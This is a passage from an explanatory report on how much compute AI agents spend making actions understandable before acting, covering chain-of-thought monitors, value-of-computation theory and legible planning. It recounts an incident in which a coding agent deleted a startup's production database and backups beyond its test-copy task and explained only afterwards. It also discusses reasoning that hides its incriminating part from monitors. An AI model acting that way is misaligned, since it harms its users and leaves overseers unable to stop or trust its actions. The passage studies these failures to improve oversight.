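# How much compute to spend making AI actions understandable before they are taken

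## What it costs to be understood before acting

AI agents are programs that carry out tasks by acting on other software, for example by editing files, running code, sending messages or changing records. A language model usually chooses each step. People who rely on an agent often want to understand an action before it happens, because some actions can't be undone. The agent can help by writing out its reasons first, taking steps an observer would expect, or pausing for approval. All of these take computing time and money, and some make the work worse.

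Suppose a company asks an agent to tidy its cloud storage, and the agent finds a customer database that looks old. The agent can delete it immediately, which takes the least time and money if the database really is unused. It can write down why it thinks the database is unused and then delete it. Writing the explanation costs a few cents and takes perhaps half a minute, but it prevents a wrong deletion only if the agent notices its mistake while writing. Or the agent can write its reasons and wait for a person or another program to approve the deletion. This takes up the reviewer's attention, but it is the only option that lets a reviewer stop the deletion.

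In April 2026, a coding agent (the editor Cursor, running the model Claude Opus 4.6) deleted the live database and backups of PocketOS, a startup that makes software for rental businesses, according to its founder, Jer Crane. The team had only asked the agent to fix a minor problem in a test copy of its system. According to Crane's account, as reported in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Claude-Powered AI Agent Deletes Production Database in 9 Seconds*, the agent deleted everything with a single command to the hosting company, and the whole sequence took nine seconds. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an entry in a public register of AI incidents, records a 30-hour outage and significant data loss. The agent gave its explanation, quoted in the title of Tom's Guide's *'I guessed instead of verifying'*, only after it had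 deleted the database.

### From tokens to actions

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are short words or pieces of longer ones. It produces them one at a time, each based on all the text before it, so a longer text costs more and takes longer. Before answering, a current model usually writes working notes, called its chain of thought. Without them, it would have to get everything right the first time. *Thinking*, a developer guide from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes how the model uses these notes to restate the question, try approaches, check intermediate results and drop those that fail.

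An agent also writes tool calls. A tool call is a short piece of structured text that names a function and its inputs, such as a delete command and the name of a database. After the model writes a call, ordinary software around the model runs the command and returns the result as more text. The model may then reason again and write another call. The operator can therefore add a check after the model writes the delete command and before the software deletes the database.

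One such check is a monitor, a program (usually another language model) that reads a system's reasoning or actions and flags trouble. After a flag, the surrounding system can block the action, replace it with a safer one, or send it for closer review (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, 2025).

The reasoning effort setting partly determines how much a model writes before it acts. OpenAI offers levels from none to max, though not every model supports all of them, and says a request usually uses between a few hundred and tens of thousands of reasoning tokens. Anthropic's *Steering thinking* describes effort as soft guidance; the only strict limit is a separate cap on total output. Even at the highest level, the model may skip reasoning on a step that merely processes a tool's result. A deletion can easily be such a step, for example when it is the twentieth in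 a routine clean-up, and then there is no chain of thought to read for it.

The company that runs the agent may not see its reasoning. Anthropic never returns the raw chain of thought to customers. They get either a summary written by a different model or an empty field, which is the default on recent models. OpenAI also hides its models' reasoning text, and both companies bill for it as output. Some Claude models can instead supply short progress updates between tool calls. In Anthropic's sample, a two-sentence update arrives before the agent edits a file, reporting that it has found why an expired login token never refreshes and is about to make the edit. Such updates take very little compute, but they are rewritten versions of the reasoning. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) warn in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* that each step away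 from the raw text can remove the hedging and backtracking that a monitor needs, or add coherence that the original lacked.

### Before the action or after it

An explanation given before an action can prevent a mistake if a person or another system reads it before the action goes ahead. An explanation given afterwards can still help people restore data, find the cause or remove the agent's permissions. How much less useful a late explanation is depends mostly on whether anyone can reverse the action. If an agent wrongly deletes the old customer database but a sound backup exists, an explanation afterwards is nearly as useful as one beforehand, and the company needs to ask for one only when something has gone wrong. PocketOS, however, lost its backups in the same command that deleted its data.

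OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) tested asking models follow-up questions after they had answered, such as whether they had done something sketchy, while they could still see their original reasoning. Monitors that read the new reasoning judged the models' behaviour more accurately, especially when the models had first worked at low effort. Monitors that saw only the follow-up answers improved less. OpenAI calls the results preliminary because it tried only a few kinds of question. An operator could also ask such questions before an action is taken, by holding a delete command the model has written, asking the model about it, and only then deciding whether to run it.

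### Writing, working and reading

Three separate costs hide in the phrase "explain before acting": producing the explanation, losing some task performance for its sake, and reading it.

The cost of producing the extra text is the easiest to work out. In an example with invented round figures, an agent writes 3,000 extra tokens before each action, at 100 tokens a second and $15 per million output tokens.

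- Money per action: 3,000 × $15 ÷ 1,000,000 = $0.045, or 4.5 cents
- Time per action: 3,000 ÷ 100 = 30 seconds
- Money per day at a million actions: 1,000,000 × $0.045 = $45,000

The delays also add up. If a million actions spread over a day each wait 30 seconds, about 350 are on hold at any moment.

Real prices in late 2026 are both above and below the invented one. OpenAI lists $10 per million output tokens for its model GPT-6 Sol, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* gives $40 for the model of that name, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives $50. At these prices, the same 3,000 tokens would cost 3, 12 or 15 cents, and explaining a million actions a day would cost $30,000 to $150,000. *DeepSeek V4 Pro gets refreshed* gives a speed of 78.1 tokens a second for that Chinese model, so the explanation would take 38 seconds instead of 30. Anthropic sells a fast mode for Fable 5.2 that runs up to 2.5 times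 as quickly at double the price, which could cut a 30-second explanation to 12 seconds and raise its price from 12 cents to 24.

Latency is the delay between a request and the resulting action or answer. When a model reasons first, most of that delay can pass before the user sees anything, so Artificial Analysis' *Comparison of Models*, a running set of independent measurements, includes reasoning time in its figure for how long the first token of an answer takes. The quickest model there, GPT-6 Luna at low effort, needs 0.6 minutes for an average benchmark task. Another 30 seconds would nearly double that, but nobody would notice the addition in an overnight job. Whether the extra time is worthwhile depends on what it might prevent. The theory of the value of computation makes this comparison exact by taking the expected gain in decision quality from a further computation and subtracting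 the value of the time and resources it uses.

Making an agent's actions understandable can reduce its task performance, a loss that doesn't appear on an invoice. Reasoning and reply count towards the same output cap, so a long explanation of why the database should be deleted may leave too little room for the rest of the clean-up. OpenAI warns that a request can reach the cap before producing any visible text, and the customer still pays for the reasoning. An operator may also choose a weaker agent because its reasoning is easier to follow. OpenAI compared large models at low effort with smaller ones at higher effort and found that the smaller ones could be nearly as capable while being easier to monitor. The smaller models needed more compute and scored slightly lower, a tradeoff OpenAI calls a "monitorability tax."

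Then a monitoring program or a person has to read the text. At Fable 5.2's input price of $8 per million tokens, a monitor can read 3,000 tokens for 2.4 cents, not counting its own output. A person would need about ten minutes to read the same text carefully, since it comes to something over 2,000 English words. At an illustrative wage of $30 an hour, that costs $5, more than a hundred times what the agent spent on writing it. For a million actions a day, the total would be $5 million a day. No company will pay $5 per action to review routine file edits, though it might well pay that to review the deletion of a customer database.

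### Legible, faithful, monitorable

What the money buys depends on which quality of the explanation one means, and people often run three of them together.

Legibility is how easily an observer can follow a text, or infer a goal from the actions taken towards it. If an agent writes "cust_old 0 hits 90d, rm ok", an engineer may be able to decode it, but a manager will not. "Nobody has queried the old customer database for 90 days, so it is safe to delete" is more legible, but no more likely to be true. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) proposes that developers publish legibility scores from 0 (unintelligible) to 4 (easy to follow). A language model, calibrated against human ratings, would assign the scores without considering whether the reasoning is correct.

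Faithfulness is how well a stated explanation matches what drives the system's decisions. Suppose the agent writes that sentence about the 90 days, but would have deleted any database with "old" in its name. The explanation is legible, and the fact in it may be correct, but it still misleads the reader. Davies and Bearman describe this kind of failure as justifying an answer after the model has settled on it. In the other two failures they describe, a model may depend on the computation that goes with writing the tokens while the words reflect none of it, or it may carry its real reasoning in word choices that an ordinary reader cannot decode.

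Monitorability is how accurately a monitor can determine a specified property of a system's behaviour from what it is shown. The property must always be specified, because a monitor may be good at telling whether the agent checked for recent queries but very bad at telling whether the database falls under a legal duty to keep records. Monitorability depends on the monitor as much as on the agent, since a better monitor can learn more from the same text.

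The difference between faithfulness and monitorability shows in how researchers test them. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) studies models after training for shorter reasoning. It scores faithfulness by giving a predictor the model's reasoning and answer on one input and asking it to predict the model's answer on a similar input.

To measure monitorability, the experimenters introduce something that changes the model's answer and test whether a monitor that reads only the reasoning can detect the influence.

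Faithful reasoning and reasoning that a reviewer can judge correctly are separate qualities, and either can appear without evidence of the other. Li and colleagues had language models look for security holes in code. One model claimed that null characters inside a piece of text would make a program reserve too little memory for it. A jury of three language models saw the code, the reasoning, the answer and a reference answer, and all three accepted the claim. Human reviewers rejected it because every function involved stops at the same null character. The jury misjudged the argument, and a more faithful account of the same mistake would not have helped. Li and colleagues also tested the reverse case, using factual questions that included a hint from a supposed authority. A monitor correctly identified which answers the hint had changed, but seven analyses of the network's internals failed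 to isolate a compact mechanism behind the change, so nobody could confirm that the reasoning was faithful. The set of cases was small, and a simple rule based only on the final answers did just as well as the monitor.

### The part that comes free

The figure of 4.5 cents counts all 3,000 tokens as extra, but the model would usually have written many of them anyway to do the task. If the agent uses 2,000 tokens to work out whether any live service still depends on the database, and another 1,000 to explain this to a reader, only the last 1,000 are extra. They cost 1.5 cents and add ten seconds.

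Korbak and colleagues trace models' need to think out loud on some tasks to the design of the transformer, the type of network behind nearly all leading language models. Information moves through a transformer's layers in one direction, so a result from a late layer can get back to an early one only if the model writes it down as a token and reads it again. A long enough series of dependent steps therefore has to pass through the text, which works as the model's memory. Because models learn language from human writing, people can read this text by default. Korbak and colleagues distinguish this need from a propensity to think out loud on tasks that don't require it. A monitor can read that reasoning too, but training can remove the propensity more easily.

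Some buyers must pay for at least some of this compute. Anthropic does not let customers switch off reasoning on Claude Fable 5.2, and OpenAI rejects requests that set the effort of GPT-6.2 Astra to "none".

Written reasoning takes no extra compute only when a problem is hard enough that the model must write to solve it. Deleting a database is not that hard, since the command fits on one line. Korbak and colleagues concede that some dangerous actions will need little reasoning, especially as people give agents more high-stakes work, and that a model may write down harmless reasoning while the incriminating part stays in its internal numbers. The amount that models must write is also falling. Davies and Bearman cite OpenAI's disclosure that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, can complete a greatly expanded set of tasks with no chain of thought. For those tasks, written reasoning is no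 longer a by-product of the work, so producing any of it takes extra compute.

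## Deciding when to stop computing

When an explanation takes extra compute, someone has to decide how much to use. Since the 1950s, economists and computer scientists have studied the general problem of how long to think before acting. Their theory applies to explanations as well as plans, but only if it counts someone's understanding as a benefit.

### From good enough to best under limits

Herbert Simon, an economist who later helped to found AI research, argued in a 1955 article that people lack the information and computing capacity to know every option, work out every consequence and pick the best, as standard economic theory assumed they did. He proposed that they instead set a level that would satisfy them and take the first option that reaches it. Someone selling a house, for example, can set an acceptable price and take the first offer that meets it, without estimating all the offers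 that might still come. Simon later called this view of human choice bounded rationality.

The agent that wants to delete an old customer database could follow the same rule and stop checking once it has found no queries in the past 90 days. But nothing in the rule justifies choosing 90 days over 30 or 365. *Monitor-Generate-Verify (MGV)* (Oh and Gobet, 2025) summarises a later school in psychology that treats a thinker's limits as part of the problem. It judges a thinker by weighing the quality of its decisions against the effort of reaching them. On this view, 90 days is the right limit only if looking further back would not prevent enough harm from mistakes to justify the extra compute.

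In *Reasoning About Beliefs and Actions Under Computational Resource Constraints*, Eric Horvitz (1987) describes a program that monitors an intensive-care patient whose breathing symptoms are changing quickly. The program estimates the probability of a certain condition, and the estimate determines whether the patient gets a costly treatment. More computing makes the estimate more precise, but the patient is gasping for breath in the meantime. Horvitz therefore multiplies the value of the estimate by a discount that shrinks from one towards zero over time, at a rate that a physician sets beforehand. The product rises and then falls, and the program should stop at the peak, even though more computing would still improve the estimate.

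Urgency also changes which method is best. Horvitz compares a slow method that ends up more precise with one that reaches a rough answer sooner by leaving out the less important parts of the medical model. The slow method has the higher peak value while the patient is fairly stable. If the patient's oxygen starts to fall, the rough method is better, and if blood pressure collapses, a stored rule that needs almost no computing may be better than either. Horvitz sketched these value curves and did not measure them.

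### Answers that improve with time

A program can stop at the peak only if it has a usable result by then, and many programs produce none until they finish. Thomas Dean and Mark Boddy coined the term *anytime algorithm* for a procedure that can stop at any moment with a usable result and tends to give better results the longer it runs. *An Analysis of Time-Dependent Planning* (Dean and Boddy, 1988) uses the example of a robot beside a conveyor belt. A partition hides part of the belt, and objects come out from behind it at irregular intervals. The robot has to identify each object before it reaches the end of the belt. The longer the robot studies an image, the more likely it is to be right, but sometimes three objects arrive close together and it must divide its time among them.

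To divide the time well, the robot needs a performance profile for each object, a curve that gives the expected value of the result for every amount of computing time. Dean and Boddy describe several shapes. In one-shot improvement, the curve stays at zero until the procedure finishes and then jumps. With diminishing returns, each second adds less than the one before, so the curve flattens. When all the curves show diminishing returns, the best schedule gives each slice of time to whichever object gains most from it. The robot therefore keeps switching until the objects it is still working on all gain at the same rate. This rule assumes that switching adds no overhead and that a good answer about one object doesn't change the value of an answer about another.

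*Solving Time-Dependent Planning Problems* (Boddy and Dean, 1989) applied the idea to a robot courier in a simulated city, a grid with obstacles on a fifth of its squares. One planner improved the order of the deliveries, and another worked out the route from each stop to the next. Boddy and Dean first ran the planners on many random grids to measure their profiles. With a complete route, the robot's journey took about 1.07 times as long as a direct one. Without a route, it took about three times as long, because the robot had to find its way around obstacles as it met them. A scheduler then divided the computing time between the two planners so that the robot would finish its deliveries as soon as possible. It also used the robot's driving time to plan later routes.

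*Using Anytime Algorithms in Intelligent Systems* (Zilberstein, 1996) surveys ways to control systems that combine several such procedures. Zilberstein and Stuart Russell had earlier distinguished procedures that can be stopped without warning from those that need a deadline in advance. They showed that running the second kind repeatedly, with longer and longer deadlines, allows it to be stopped without warning, but that it may then need up to four times as long to reach the same quality.

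A reasoning language model works roughly like an anytime algorithm, since the operator can cut off its chain of thought and ask for an answer. *Increasing the Thinking Budget is Not All You Need* (Iacobacci, Qian and colleagues, 2025) measured accuracy at a series of thinking lengths, adding the word "Wait" whenever a model tried to finish early. Qwen3-8B, a small model, solved 23% of the problems from a 2024 American mathematics competition with no thinking, 47% with 2,000 tokens, 63% with 6,000 and 73% with 20,000. But it fell to 53% at 10,000 tokens and to 67% at 24,000. The set has only 30 problems, so each is worth more than three percentage points and some of these dips are probably chance. Returns diminish overall, but too unevenly for an operator to predict what another thousand tokens would add. Results also depend on how the model uses its tokens. Splitting the same 24,000 tokens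 equally among three separate attempts and a fourth call to merge them raised accuracy to 80%.

A profile describes the average run, but a particular run may go much better or worse. Eric Hansen and Zilberstein therefore studied programs that check their own progress. They replaced the single curve with the probability of reaching each level of quality after some further time, given the quality so far. Checking takes time, so the program also has to decide when to check next.

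### What one more computation is worth

Russell and Eric Wefald put the trade-off into a general formula, the value of computation (VOC), in 1991. De Sabbata, Sumers and colleagues (2024), in *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models*, give it in this form:

VOC(c, b) = E[ maxₐ′ E(U(a′) | b′) − maxₐ E(U(a) | b) ] − cost(c)

Here b is what the agent believes now, c is a computation it could carry out, and b′ is what it would believe afterwards. U(a) is how good the result of action a would be, and E is an average over everything the agent is unsure of. The first term in the brackets is the expected value of the action that will look best after the computation, and the second is the expected value of the action that looks best now. While any computation has a value above zero, the agent should carry out the one with the highest value and then recalculate the values. When none does,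 it should stop and act.

Suppose an agent scores 10 points for deleting an unused database, loses 1,000 for deleting one that is in use, and scores nothing for leaving the database alone. If the agent is 90% sure the database is unused, it should leave it alone, because deleting it has an expected value of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 1,000 = −91. Now suppose that reading the connection log subtracts 1 point and would settle whether the database is in use. There is a 90% chance that the log would show the agent can safely delete the database and score 10 points, so reading it has an expected value of 0.9 × 10 − 1 = 8. The agent should stop after one reading, because a second would have a value of −1 and could not change what the agent does.

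This last step can undervalue explanations. Suppose that after reading the log, the agent is 99.5% sure and has nothing else to check. Deleting now has an expected value of 0.995 × 10 − 0.005 × 1,000 = 4.95, so the agent will delete. If writing out its reasons wouldn't change its mind, the explanation's value under the formula is zero minus the penalty for the compute it uses. But a reviewer who reads the reasons might know that the tax department opens this database once a year. If the reviewer caught every wrong deletion, the explanation would save 0.005 × 1,000 = 5 points on average, or 2.5 if the reviewer caught half of them. The formula gives this result if b includes the reviewer's beliefs and the possible actions include the reviewer's veto. Whoever applies the theory therefore has to choose whose decision the computation should improve.

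### The cost of working out the cost

Calculating the formula exactly is often more work than reading the log. To find the average gain from reading it, the agent has to consider everything the log might contain, work out what it would believe in each case, and find the best action for each of those beliefs.

The agent also has to look more than one step ahead. Two logs may be inconclusive separately but conclusive together, so an agent that values them one at a time would read neither. *Learning to select computations* (2017) treats the problem as a sequence of choices in which every computation carries a penalty and only stopping to act brings a reward. An exact solution has to compare every sequence of computations the agent might carry out, and the number of sequences grows rapidly with their length. This comparison also takes computation, which a consistent agent would want to weigh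 too. Horvitz noted that the analysis would go on forever unless someone limited it by experience or rule of thumb.

Practical systems therefore take shortcuts. Russell and Wefald estimated the value of each computation separately, assuming the agent would act immediately after it. Boddy and Dean measured their performance profiles in advance, so the scheduler had little to compute while the robot was busy.

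*Thinking Before Thinking* (Dahal, Bakhtin and colleagues, 2026) reports a recent experiment at Meta in which deliberating about how to use compute helped an agent only when it had a lot of compute to direct. The agent's controller reviewed progress, listed possible next steps, judged which was worth the compute, and assigned the work. The judgement came from a language model rather than a calculation. A comparison agent chose each step in a single model call. Both agents had to reconstruct programs from the documentation and a working copy whose code they could not read, and the controller's calls came out of the same budget as the work. Using Opus 4.8 with 400 calls per program, the deliberating agent passed 56.6% of the tests and the simpler agent 62.7%. With 1,200 calls, the deliberating agent led by 67.2% to 65.3%. The gap was wider with GPT-5.5, at 71.5% to 63.7%, though there the simpler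 agent stopped after using only about 18% of its calls.

### Ten seconds for planning and explaining

Horvitz listed a physician's inability to understand the rationale for a recommendation, along with delay, as a drawback of computing. He suggested that the value of a medical program might depend on its speed, accuracy and clarity of explanation. Boddy and Dean noted that one algorithm can have several performance profiles, each for a different quality of its results. Two such profiles are enough to show how explaining competes with planning.

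A hypothetical agent must act within D seconds. It spends t seconds planning the action and e seconds explaining it to a reviewer, so t + e = D. Its task value is 100(1 − exp(−t/4)) points, and its explanation value is 30(1 − exp(−e/2)) points, where exp(x) means 2.718… to the power x. Both planning and explaining have diminishing returns, and they can't earn more than 100 and 30 points respectively.

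The slope of each curve gives the gain from a little more time:

- Planning: 25 exp(−t/4) points per second
- Explaining: 15 exp(−e/2) points per second

If the agent divides its time in the best way and spends some on each, the two slopes must be equal. Otherwise it could move a moment from the activity with the lower slope to the one with the higher slope and come out ahead. This is Dean and Boddy's scheduling rule again, and economists know it as the equal-marginal-value condition:

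25 exp(−t/4) = 15 exp(−e/2)

Taking logarithms of both sides gives e = t/2 − 2 ln(5/3). Since t + e = D, it follows that

t = ⅔ (D + 2 ln(5/3)), or about ⅔ (D + 1.02)

With D = 10 seconds, the agent spends about 7.3 seconds planning (t) and about 2.7 seconds explaining (e), and another second of either would add about 4 points. Compared with planning for the full ten seconds, the agent loses 7.7 points of task value and gains 22 points of explanation value.

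At the start, planning adds 25 points a second and explaining adds 15, so the agent should do nothing but plan until the gain from planning has dropped to 15 points a second. This takes 4 ln(5/3), or about 2.04, seconds. If the deadline is shorter than that, the agent should spend no time explaining.

| Deadline (seconds) | Planning | Explaining | Share spent explaining | Task value | Explanation value |
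|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.0 | 0 | 0% | 39.3 | 0 |
| 5 | 4.0 | 1.0 | 20% | 63.3 | 11.7 |
| 10 | 7.3 | 2.7 | 27% | 84.1 | 22.0 |
| 20 | 14.0 | 6.0 | 30% | 97.0 | 28.5 |

The share of time spent explaining an action rises as the deadline gets longer but never quite reaches a third. An operator who allots a fixed percentage of the time to explanation will therefore allot too much for urgent actions or too little for those with longer deadlines.

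These results depend on the explanation's value. If that value rises from 30 points to 60 because the reviewer might prevent a disaster, explaining initially gains 30 points a second, more than planning does even at the start. The best explaining time then rises only from 2.7 to 3.6 seconds with a ten-second deadline, but from zero to 0.9 seconds, nearly half the time available, with a two-second deadline. Estimates of an explanation's value therefore matter most when time is short. An operator who counts only part of that value will spend less time explaining.

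When to stop also depends on how an explanation's value grows as it is written. A partial explanation may be useless, for instance if it breaks off before naming the database. Suppose that an explanation takes exactly three seconds to write and is worth 30 points when complete and nothing before. The agent should then write no explanation if the deadline is under about 5.3 seconds and a full one if it is longer, because stopping partway would use time without adding any value.

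The example also treats planning and explaining as separate tasks with separate values, but they rarely are. When the planning text already explains the action, e should cover only the extra writing.

### How language models ration their thinking

Developers of commercial models leave much of the decision about when to stop computing to the customer, who picks a level of reasoning effort before knowing how hard the task will be. Researchers have tried to build a better stopping rule into the model or the software around it.

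De Sabbata and colleagues trained small models to follow the value-of-computation formula without calculating it in use. They scored each chain of thought with this reward:

reward = log p(correct answer | question, chain) − log p(correct answer | question) − γ × tokens

The first two terms measure how much the chain raises the model's probability of giving the correct answer. The last is a length penalty, which favours shorter reasoning during training, and γ sets the penalty per token. The model generated four chains for each question. The researchers kept those that scored above the average for that question and trained the model on them, repeating the process for a total of five rounds. The model thus learned to think for about the right length of time, and the compute-intensive work of valuing computations took place during training.

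The questions covered school science, common sense, arithmetic and logic. The baseline was STaR, an older method that trains on reasoning chains that lead to correct answers, regardless of their length. Compared with STaR, the new reward cut Llama-3.1-8B's average output from 215 tokens to 146 (32%), while accuracy went from 61.9% to 63.5%. For the smaller Llama-3.2-3B, output fell from 223 tokens to 171 and accuracy went from 47.4% to 50.1%. The margins of error on accuracy overlap, so only the reduction in tokens is a clear gain. The models also learned to write less on easy questions than on hard ones.

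This reward treats every question separately. *ROI-Reasoning* (Zhao, Tian and colleagues, 2026) instead gave a model a shared limit of 1,024 or 512 tokens for three mathematics problems, which it had to answer in a fixed order. Before each problem, the model had to write a tag that either predicted how many tokens it would use (under 256, 256 to 512, or more than 512) or marked the problem as not worth trying. In the final stage of training, a correct answer earned a point only if the tag also matched the number of tokens the model then used.

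On papers that put harder problems early, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct scored 0.49 out of 3 with the larger budget and 0.15 with the smaller one before this training. After it, the model scored 1.12 and 0.93. DeepSeek-V3.2, which is more than 400 times as large, scored 0.87 and 0.49. Zhao and colleagues also trained a version of the small model only for correct answers, without tags, and it scored 1.19 and 0.68. Compared with that version, predicting token use helped only when tokens were very scarce. Meta's controller, by contrast, did worst on small budgets, probably because it needs several model calls for every decision, whereas a tag takes only a few tokens.

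Another approach is to stop the model once its confidence is high enough, which brings back Simon's difficulty of choosing the level. In *Conformal Thinking* (Wang, Suresh and colleagues, 2026), the operator chooses an acceptable error rate, and software calculates the level from a set of problems with known answers. After each paragraph of reasoning, the software estimates how confident the model is in its current answer. It stops the model if confidence passes an upper threshold. It also stops the model if confidence falls below a lower threshold that rises during the run, because slow progress suggests that the problem is too hard. This is close to Hansen and Zilberstein's approach, but uses confidence as a proxy for quality.

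Wang and colleagues tested whether the error rates stayed within the chosen limits, using Qwen3-8B on competition mathematics. They set the thresholds on 50 randomly drawn problems, tested them on the rest, and repeated this 40 times. The error rates stayed within the limits when the thresholds included a safety margin for the small sample, but often exceeded them without it. The lower threshold saved the most tokens when at least half of the problems were too hard for the model, because it would otherwise have kept reasoning on those until the token budget ran out. This threshold became less reliable when the new problems needed longer reasoning than the 50 had. Wang and colleagues tested only mathematics and science questions, mainly because existing measures of confidence don't work for less structured tasks, such as deciding whether to delete a database.

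Models without such help ration a shared budget badly. In *Thinking Hard, Not Smart*, Fan, Cheng and colleagues (August 2026) gave seven models exams of 5, 10 or 20 mathematics questions, with a single token budget for each exam. The models could see how many points each question was worth, and could skip questions, change the order or come back later. Five were open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, and the other two were DeepSeek-V4 Flash and DeepSeek-V4 Pro. The study did not test the strongest closed models.

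The models mostly started at the top and worked down, although a sensible candidate would put effort where it earns the most points per token. In the table below, a correlation of 0 means no relationship and −1 means that effort always falls as the other quantity rises. An attempt counts as serious if the model used at least 200 tokens on it or returned to it.

| Questions in the exam | Correlation of effort with position | Correlation of effort with points | Questions seriously attempted (five open models) |
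|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | −0.17 | 0.00 | 80% |
| 10 | −0.38 | +0.04 | 61% |
| 20 | −0.48 | +0.11 | 40% |

In one set of ten-question exams, 32% of the tokens went to questions that the same model got wrong even when given each one alone with up to 40,960 tokens. When easy questions carried the most points, the two DeepSeek-V4 models scored 16 to 19 points lower out of 100 with the hard questions first than with the easy ones first. An instruction to plan the budget raised the share of questions that the open models seriously attempted in the longest exams from 40% to 54%, but they still almost entirely ignored how many points each question carried. In those exams, all seven models would have scored higher, by 5 points on average, if every question had received an equal share of the tokens.

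Fan and colleagues did not test explanations, but an agent usually explains an action after working out what to do. A model that uses too many tokens on whatever comes first would therefore leave too few for the explanation. An operator who wants an explanation should probably reserve tokens for it separately rather than rely on the model to leave enough.

### What these objectives leave out

All four studies weigh the tokens used against the number of correct answers. None of them counts a person's or a monitor's understanding of the reasoning as a benefit.

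De Sabbata and colleagues' reward shows the effect most clearly. If two chains make the correct answer equally likely, the shorter one scores higher, even if it is shorter only because it drops the words that make it readable. They set γ at 0.1, so ten extra tokens lower the reward by one point. To offset that, those tokens must make the model about 2.7 times as likely to give the correct answer. A sentence that helps only the reviewer doesn't change that likelihood, so it always lowers the reward. Conformal Thinking has a different drawback for readers. When it stops a model, it makes the model state its answer immediately, so the text may end before the model has given the reasons for its answer.

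Two of the systems produce information useful to an observer as a side effect. The tags in ROI-Reasoning predict in advance whether a problem will be quick, long or hopeless for the model, but don't include the reasons. The training rewards accurate tags. Meta's agent records which earlier results went into each later step. Dahal and colleagues used these records to separate runs that never found a correct answer from runs that found one but submitted something else.

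De Sabbata and colleagues' reward could account for the reader with one more term, for how much better a reviewer judges the answer after reading the chain. This is hard to measure because the dataset includes correct answers, but someone has to test a reader's understanding of each chain. At full size, each training round produced about 16,000 chains, which would take a person about 137 hours to read at half a minute each. A monitor could read them much faster, but the model would then learn to write for that monitor.

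Pathfinder, a medical program from the 1980s, helped doctors diagnose diseases of the lymph nodes. Its strategy was to find out next whatever would give the most information, and doctors found the resulting advice hard to follow. *The Use of a Heuristic Problem-Solving Hierarchy to Facilitate the Explanation*, by Horvitz, Heckerman and colleagues, describes how the program's designers changed the computation itself to suit its readers. They organised the strategy into a hierarchy of simpler problem-solving steps so that the program could explain what it was doing.

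## Plans that an observer can follow

Pathfinder's designers reorganised the program's reasoning because doctors could not follow its advice. Robotics researchers have studied a similar trade-off in planners, which are programs that find a sequence of actions to reach a goal. A planner can give up some efficiency and choose actions that an observer will understand without help, or it can keep the most efficient plan and explain it. Planners already assign a numerical penalty to every action, so researchers have been able to use these penalties to compare the two options.

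### Making the goal obvious

Suppose two bottles stand close together on a table and a robot arm reaches for the one on the right. A straight reach is shortest, but for much of the way the hand could be heading for either bottle. If the hand swings out to the right first, a person at the table can tell sooner which bottle the robot will take. Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013), in *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion*, call the straight reach predictable, because someone who knew the goal would expect it. They call the curved reach legible, because someone who doesn't know the goal can infer it quickly. A software agent could do something similar by renaming a database "cust_old_to_delete" an hour before deleting it. The task doesn't require the new name, but anyone who looks at the list of databases can see that this one is going to be deleted.

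The measure of legibility relies on a simple model of the observer, who expects the robot to move efficiently. A goal therefore becomes less probable the more of a detour the path so far would be on the way to it:

P(goal | path so far) ∝ P(goal) × exp(−detour)

Here ∝ means "is proportional to", and P(goal) is how likely the observer thought the goal was before the robot moved. The detour is the cost of the path so far, plus the cheapest way to finish from there, minus the cheapest way to reach the goal from the start. A path's legibility is the average probability that the observer gives to the true goal during the movement:

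legibility = ∫ P(true goal | path up to t) f(t) dt ÷ ∫ f(t) dt

The weight f(t) falls during the movement, so an early hint counts for more than a late one. For a movement that lasts T seconds, for example, f(t) could be T − t. The planner then subtracts a penalty for inefficiency, scaled by λ, and picks the path with the highest result.

In an invented example, both bottles are 10 units from the hand, and the observer initially considers them equally likely targets. The table shows the situation after the hand has moved 4 units.

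| Path | Detour if the goal is the right-hand bottle | Detour if it is the left-hand one | Probability of the right-hand bottle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 0 | 1 | 73% |
| Slight swing | 0.3 | 2 | 85% |
| Wide swing | 0.9 | 3 | 89% |

The slight swing adds 0.3 units to the trip and raises the observer's confidence by 12 percentage points. The wide swing adds another 0.6 units but raises confidence by only 4 more points.

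*Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning* (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2014) tested the idea on 432 people recruited online. Participants watched a video of a dot, a two-armed robot called HERB or a human arm moving towards one of two objects, and some of them stopped the video as soon as they thought they knew which. Earlier correct guesses scored higher. Scores averaged 6.75 for the curved paths and 5.73 for the straight ones, while random guessing would have averaged 2.5. The difference is probably not due to chance, but it is small, with the type of path explaining about 2% of the variation in scores.

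Other participants rated how well each path matched what they had expected. The straight path got higher ratings for the dot and the human arm, but not for HERB. The researchers then asked five more people how they thought HERB would reach, and each described a different path. One thought its big hand would knock over the other object, and another expected it to grasp the bottle from above. The formula needs a measure of how efficient each path is, and these people disagreed about which path would be efficient for HERB.

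Exaggerating a path more eventually stops making it more legible. Dragan and Srinivasa made seven paths for the dot, each with a higher cap on path cost than the last, and showed them to about 300 people. Legibility rose until the cap reached 40 and did not improve from 40 to 320. They then showed another 90 people only the first half of a path. People were more confident in the right goal with a cap of 40 than with 320, where they more often suspected that the dot was heading for neither goal. The formula does not predict this, because it assumes an observer who considers only the listed goals and not the possibility that the robot has broken down. Dragan and Srinivasa therefore recommend a cap, which works like a penalty on path cost.

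Dragan, Bauman and colleagues found in *Effects of Robot Motion on Human-Robot Collaboration* that legible motion made physical collaboration between a person and a robot more fluent. The robot also has to consider where the person is. Nikolaidis, Dragan and Srinivasa point out in *Viewpoint-Based Legibility Optimization* that earlier methods assumed an observer who sees everything, whereas a person has a single viewpoint. A swing that is obvious from above may be hard to see from across the table, in which case the robot takes a longer path for little benefit.

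### Legible plans from ordinary planners

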